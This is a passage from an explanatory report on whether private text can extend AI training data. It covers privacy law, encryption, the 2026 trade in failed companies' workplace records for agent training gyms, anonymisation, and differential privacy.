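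IFP says that the components exist and add about as much overhead as ordinary web encryption. The overhead claim is hard to believe for homomorphic encryption, one of the listed methods, which lets computers calculate with data they cannot read and is still far slower than normal computing. The scheme could still make it easier to combine data from competing companies. But even if every owner joined, the 3,500T tokens of text would delay exhaustion by only 2.3 years at the growth rate Villalobos and his co-authors use. Any larger gain would have to come from the records and sensor data.

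## Whether private text can be used

Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers could gain the full year and a half from private text. Training on it would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected their writing to be used this way, and would probably face legal challenges. Social media posts are probably much worse training material than web pages. And rival companies each hold part of the text, so no single training run is likely to include all of it.

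The impact statement also raises the privacy risk that a model trained on private messages could reveal sensitive details from them to its users. The two harms need different remedies, because a developer's efforts to stop a model from repeating secrets do not help someone who objects to a company training on their messages at all.

The paper makes all three arguments in one paragraph and cites no evidence for them. By December 2026, the privacy argument had held up well for personal messages in Europe, but much less well for messages people write at work in the United States.

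### Personal messages and the law

The clearest test so far is the *DPC statement on AI agents*, which Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), published on 4 December 2026. The commission enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, against many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

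Several of these companies had planned to train models on private messages read by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user, such as sorting an inbox or drafting replies. The user connects the agent to an email or messaging account, and it has to read the messages to do its job. The commission told the companies that training on these messages is a serious intrusion into people's private space and does not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The commission did not name the companies.

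So Villalobos and colleagues were right about the legal trouble, but developers evidently wanted the messages. The result is less final than a court ruling. The companies backed down, the commission has not set out its legal reasoning in detail, and the commitments cover only Europe, according to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge*.

The hardest problem is getting consent from the other people in a conversation. Suppose a woman connects an agent to her inbox and agrees to let the company train on what the agent finds, including her brother's emails about his divorce and his health. Her brother has not agreed to this, and as the commission points out, people in his position probably do not know that the agent exists. A right to opt out does not help him, since he has no reason to look for the form.

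A company could train only on messages written by users who consent, but those messages would still contain facts about other people, and replies would make less sense without the emails they answer. In a group chat of ten people, one person's consent would cover perhaps a tenth of the text.

US law is much more permissive. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars email and messaging providers from giving message contents to outsiders unless the sender or a recipient consents. The act also mostly leaves providers free to look at what they store. Some states are stricter. California, for example, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before someone records it. For most Americans, then, a company's own promises matter more than any statute.

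Google said in November 2025 that it does not use Gmail content to train its Gemini models. Meta said the same year that it does not train on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta's AI. That exception means one person in the chat can decide for everyone else.

### Which messages companies can read

The paper's argument about rival companies is weakest for instant messages, because all the messages it counts are in Meta's apps. Meta would not need a deal with anyone to use them.

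However, Meta cannot read most of them. WhatsApp has used end-to-end encryption for personal messages since 2016, so only the participants' devices hold the keys. Meta's servers pass along scrambled text and normally delete it after delivery. Meta began making this encryption the default for personal chats on Messenger in December 2023, but did not make it the default for everyone on Instagram.

Neither Section 3.3 nor Appendix C mentions encryption, although it affects the message estimate more than any of the three objections. The paper's figure of 100 billion messages a day covers all of Meta's apps, but its reference list includes a 2020 news story whose headline gives roughly that many for WhatsApp alone. These figures are hard to reconcile, but WhatsApp, which encrypts its messages, must account for a large share of the total. Most of the quadrillion tokens were therefore probably unreadable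 to Meta years before the paper came out, and Meta may not have stored them at all.

Without the messages, the time Meta could gain from its own apps falls from 1.4 years to about 0.2. The gain from all closed platforms and messages together is 1.8 years, which falls to 1.1 without the messages.

The limits of encryption also help explain why AI agents worried the Irish regulator. An encrypted message is readable on the phone where it arrives, so an agent with access to that phone can read it too. An AI system can also read encrypted chats that users choose to share with it.

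Large email providers usually store messages in a form they can read, because they need to filter spam and let people search old messages. Gmail is probably the largest store of private messages that a single Western company can read. Educating Silicon estimates that it holds 400T tokens, which would delay the exhaustion of training data by about eight months if Google used them all. Google's own promise and, in Europe, the law keep it from doing so.

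Public posts on closed platforms are the easiest to use. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on public posts and comments by adults in the EU, who can opt out. It was already doing this elsewhere. So some of the text that Villalobos and colleagues count as non-public is already used for training, at least by the company that holds it.

### The trade in workplace records

Villalobos and his co-authors may well be right about the quality of social media posts, but their argument does not extend to all private text. They define one dataset as better than another if training on it gives a better model at a similar size. They cite no such test for social media posts, and they note that the quality of instant messages "is not well documented". They also write that the right data depends on the skills a developer wants a model to have. The right data for teaching a model office work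 may therefore be other people's office work.

A market for private text grew quickly in 2026. By April, when Forbes described the trade, SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, had arranged nearly 100 sales of code, emails and messages from the workplace chat app Slack, according to Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*. By October, the company's data marketplace had handled over 150 deals, and 47% of its shutdowns included a sale of code or data, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). TechSpot's summary of the Forbes story includes what each seller received.

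Buyers approach healthy companies too. In *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, Shao (2026) describes a Paris firm that licenses emails, chats and project files and turns them into training material for leading US labs. About 70 organizations have signed up, including law firms, finance firms and research labs.

Mercor, a data supplier to OpenAI and Anthropic, sent an offer to the software startup Warmly eight days after Warmly announced its sale to another company. Warmly's chief executive turned down this offer and several others, according to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) by the Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社). WIRED reviewed similar pitches in November, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026).

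The largest known deal is the sale to Google of data from Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that the data includes an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages.

| Owner of the records | Price | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Startups closing through SimpleClosure | $10,000 to $100,000 each | TechSpot |
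| Companies licensing to Ooak | $50,000 to $1 million per deal | Shao |
| Warmly | up to $300,000, refused | 财联社 |
| Companies in the pitches WIRED saw | $350,000 to $1.8 million | Newsroom America |
| Spirit Airlines | $10 million | Smalley |

The brokers' pitches also claimed that labs spend more than $45 billion on private data. The brokers were trying to make a sale, and the known trade is far smaller. Ooak's annualized revenue is just over $100 million. Protege, another broker, handled at least $100 million of data deals in the first seven or eight months of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. If the $45 billion figure has any basis, it probably includes work that labs commission from experts, which is a different business.

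### Why the token count misses their value

The Spirit archive is a tiny source of text. It holds about 10 billion tokens, based on the averages used for the worldwide estimates (62.5 tokens per email and 7.1 per message). Work emails may be longer. In an appendix on tokenizers, Villalobos and colleagues include a sample of emails from the energy company Enron that average about 470 tokens each. At that length, the Spirit archive would hold about 50 billion tokens, which would delay exhaustion by roughly one hour.

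Google's $10 million therefore works out to $200 to $1,000 per million tokens. The true price is somewhat lower, because the archive also includes spreadsheets, calendars and code. At the same price, the paper's quadrillion tokens of instant messages would cost between $200 billion and $1 trillion, which is more than anyone would pay for ordinary training text.

Buyers pay so much because they often use the records to build simulated workplaces, called reinforcement learning gyms, where agents practice. The developer gives an agent a task and copies of the tools an employee would use. The agent attempts the task repeatedly. A checker scores each attempt, and training makes the successful steps more likely in later ones. Gizmodo contrasts these gyms with the books, articles and forum threads that earlier models learned from.

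财联社 gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. An IT ticket records the complaint, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email contains the solution, and the code history shows the change that fixed it. These records might come to a few thousand tokens of text, but they can also be used as an exercise with a realistic problem, misleading clues and a known answer, which a model can attempt thousands of times.

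Records of outcomes are as useful as records of conversations. Ooak's chief executive, Pierre-Louis Vouteau, told Shao that web pages mostly record what people wrote, while company files also show what they were trying to do and how it turned out. For instance, an inventory order can be matched with records of whether the goods reached the warehouse. Many of the companies that sold their files had failed, but that may not make the files much less useful. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a simulated holding company for agents to work in, told Forbes that testing models accurately requires the noise of real workplaces.

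Another reason the amount of text is a poor guide to price is that Surge AI, which buys records for its own gyms, finds variety more useful than volume. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, said that one company's Slack history can be worth more than another company's Slack, email and calendars combined.

It is still uncertain how much real workplace data improves the models. MIT Technology Review found that no company has released tests comparing it with the alternatives, according to Newsroom America. Ooak has begun training small models on the records it licenses to see whether their scores improve, but it has a financial interest in the result because it sells the data. Demand could also fall if agents become able to apply what they learn in one office to another, since labs would then need fewer examples.

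### Removing the names

Sellers say they remove personal details before a lab sees the records. This is harder for a simulated workplace than for ordinary training text. For an agent to follow a decision from an email to a ticket to a spreadsheet, each person must have the same substitute name in all three. Ooak's software does this, then its staff check the result and the company that supplied the records approves the release.

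The Spirit sale agreement requires the same kind of consistency, which it calls referential integrity. This consistency makes the data more useful, but it also makes people easier to identify. A former colleague who recognizes one incident, such as an argument after a delayed flight, could work out who a substitute name refers to and then read everything else under that name.

The Association of Flight Attendants objected to the sale in August on similar grounds. It argued in a court filing that employee data was more confidential than customer data but "receives far less protection" (quoted in Hong 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). Google replied that it would receive no personal information, because a third party would clean the data first. Under the original agreement, however, Google would choose that third party and pay for its work, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid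 for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*.

The union asked for stronger protection rather than trying to stop the sale, and it got much of what it wanted. Google agreed to exclude medical records, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary files and identity documents, promised not to try to re-identify anyone, and accepted a review by an independent assessor chosen jointly with the union. The union then withdrew its objection, and a bankruptcy judge approved the sale on 17 November.

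Critics still doubt that removing names is enough. One privacy executive told Smalley that whenever people copy, license or steal such a dataset, someone finds a way to connect the details. The general counsel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supported the flight attendants in court, made a similar point to WIRED, quoted in EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. Even the chief executive of Protege, which sells such data, told Forbes that badly anonymized records could leak into a model's output.

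Most American workers, unlike the flight attendants, have no union to negotiate for them. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a bill in Washington state that would stop employers from selling workers' communications, even with the names removed. Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, said state law currently lets employers treat these messages "like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs".

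Such sales would be harder in Europe. SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from failed startups to train its Grok models, but Constantin (2026) points out in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that under European law a bankrupt company cannot sell data it never had the right to sell.

The trade also weakens the paper's argument about rival companies. Brokers can collect records from many owners and supply them to the same lab. This works for small companies, for which $300,000 is a lot of money, but it would not work for Meta or Google, which compete with the likely buyers.

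### Conversations with chatbots

AI companies already hold one kind of private text in readable form, the messages people write to their chatbots. As of late 2025, OpenAI trained on consumer conversations unless the user opted out. That autumn, Anthropic began asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats, with permission turned on by default. Neither company trained on business customers' conversations by default. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) notes that few rules directly govern how companies use what people tell chatbots, so the companies' own promises matter a lot.

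Consent is simpler for chatbot conversations than for email, because only one participant is a person. But the user can't consent for everyone mentioned, since people paste in emails from colleagues or ask for advice about a friend.

A year of what people type to OpenAI's models, roughly estimated at 4.6T tokens, would delay exhaustion by only about four days. But users also show where a model went wrong by correcting it, rephrasing the question or giving up. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that models will probably need to learn from interactions with the world, possibly including users' messages, to surpass what humans know about it.

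### Training with a privacy guarantee

A mathematical method called differential privacy offers more protection against leaks than removing names. Training proceeds in small steps, each of which adjusts the model to a batch of examples. The developer limits how much any one example can change the model, then adds random noise to each adjustment. The result is a guarantee that including or leaving out one example hardly changes the trained model. More exactly, for any set of possible outcomes S and any two datasets A and B that differ in one example,

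P(outcome in S with A) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S with B) + δ

Here ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy the method gives up, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Smaller values mean stronger privacy but require more noise, which makes the model worse.

Google trained VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model released in September 2025, from scratch with differential privacy. It used an ε of 2, so one training example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from the allowance δ. Google's researchers found the model roughly as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. A developer that trained this way throughout would give up about five years of progress to gain at most about two years of text. Training normally on public text, and adding noise only in a final stage on private text, would reduce capability much less.

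The guarantee may also protect less than people expect. VaultGemma's guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens. Someone who discusses an illness in hundreds of messages would appear in many sequences, and the model could still learn about the illness. Protecting everything a person wrote would take more noise. Protecting everything others wrote about them would be even harder, because the developer would first have to find that text.

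Differential privacy could in principle greatly reduce the risk of leaks described in the paper's impact statement. It would probably not satisfy the Irish regulator, which objects to training on private messages as an intrusion, whatever the model reveals.
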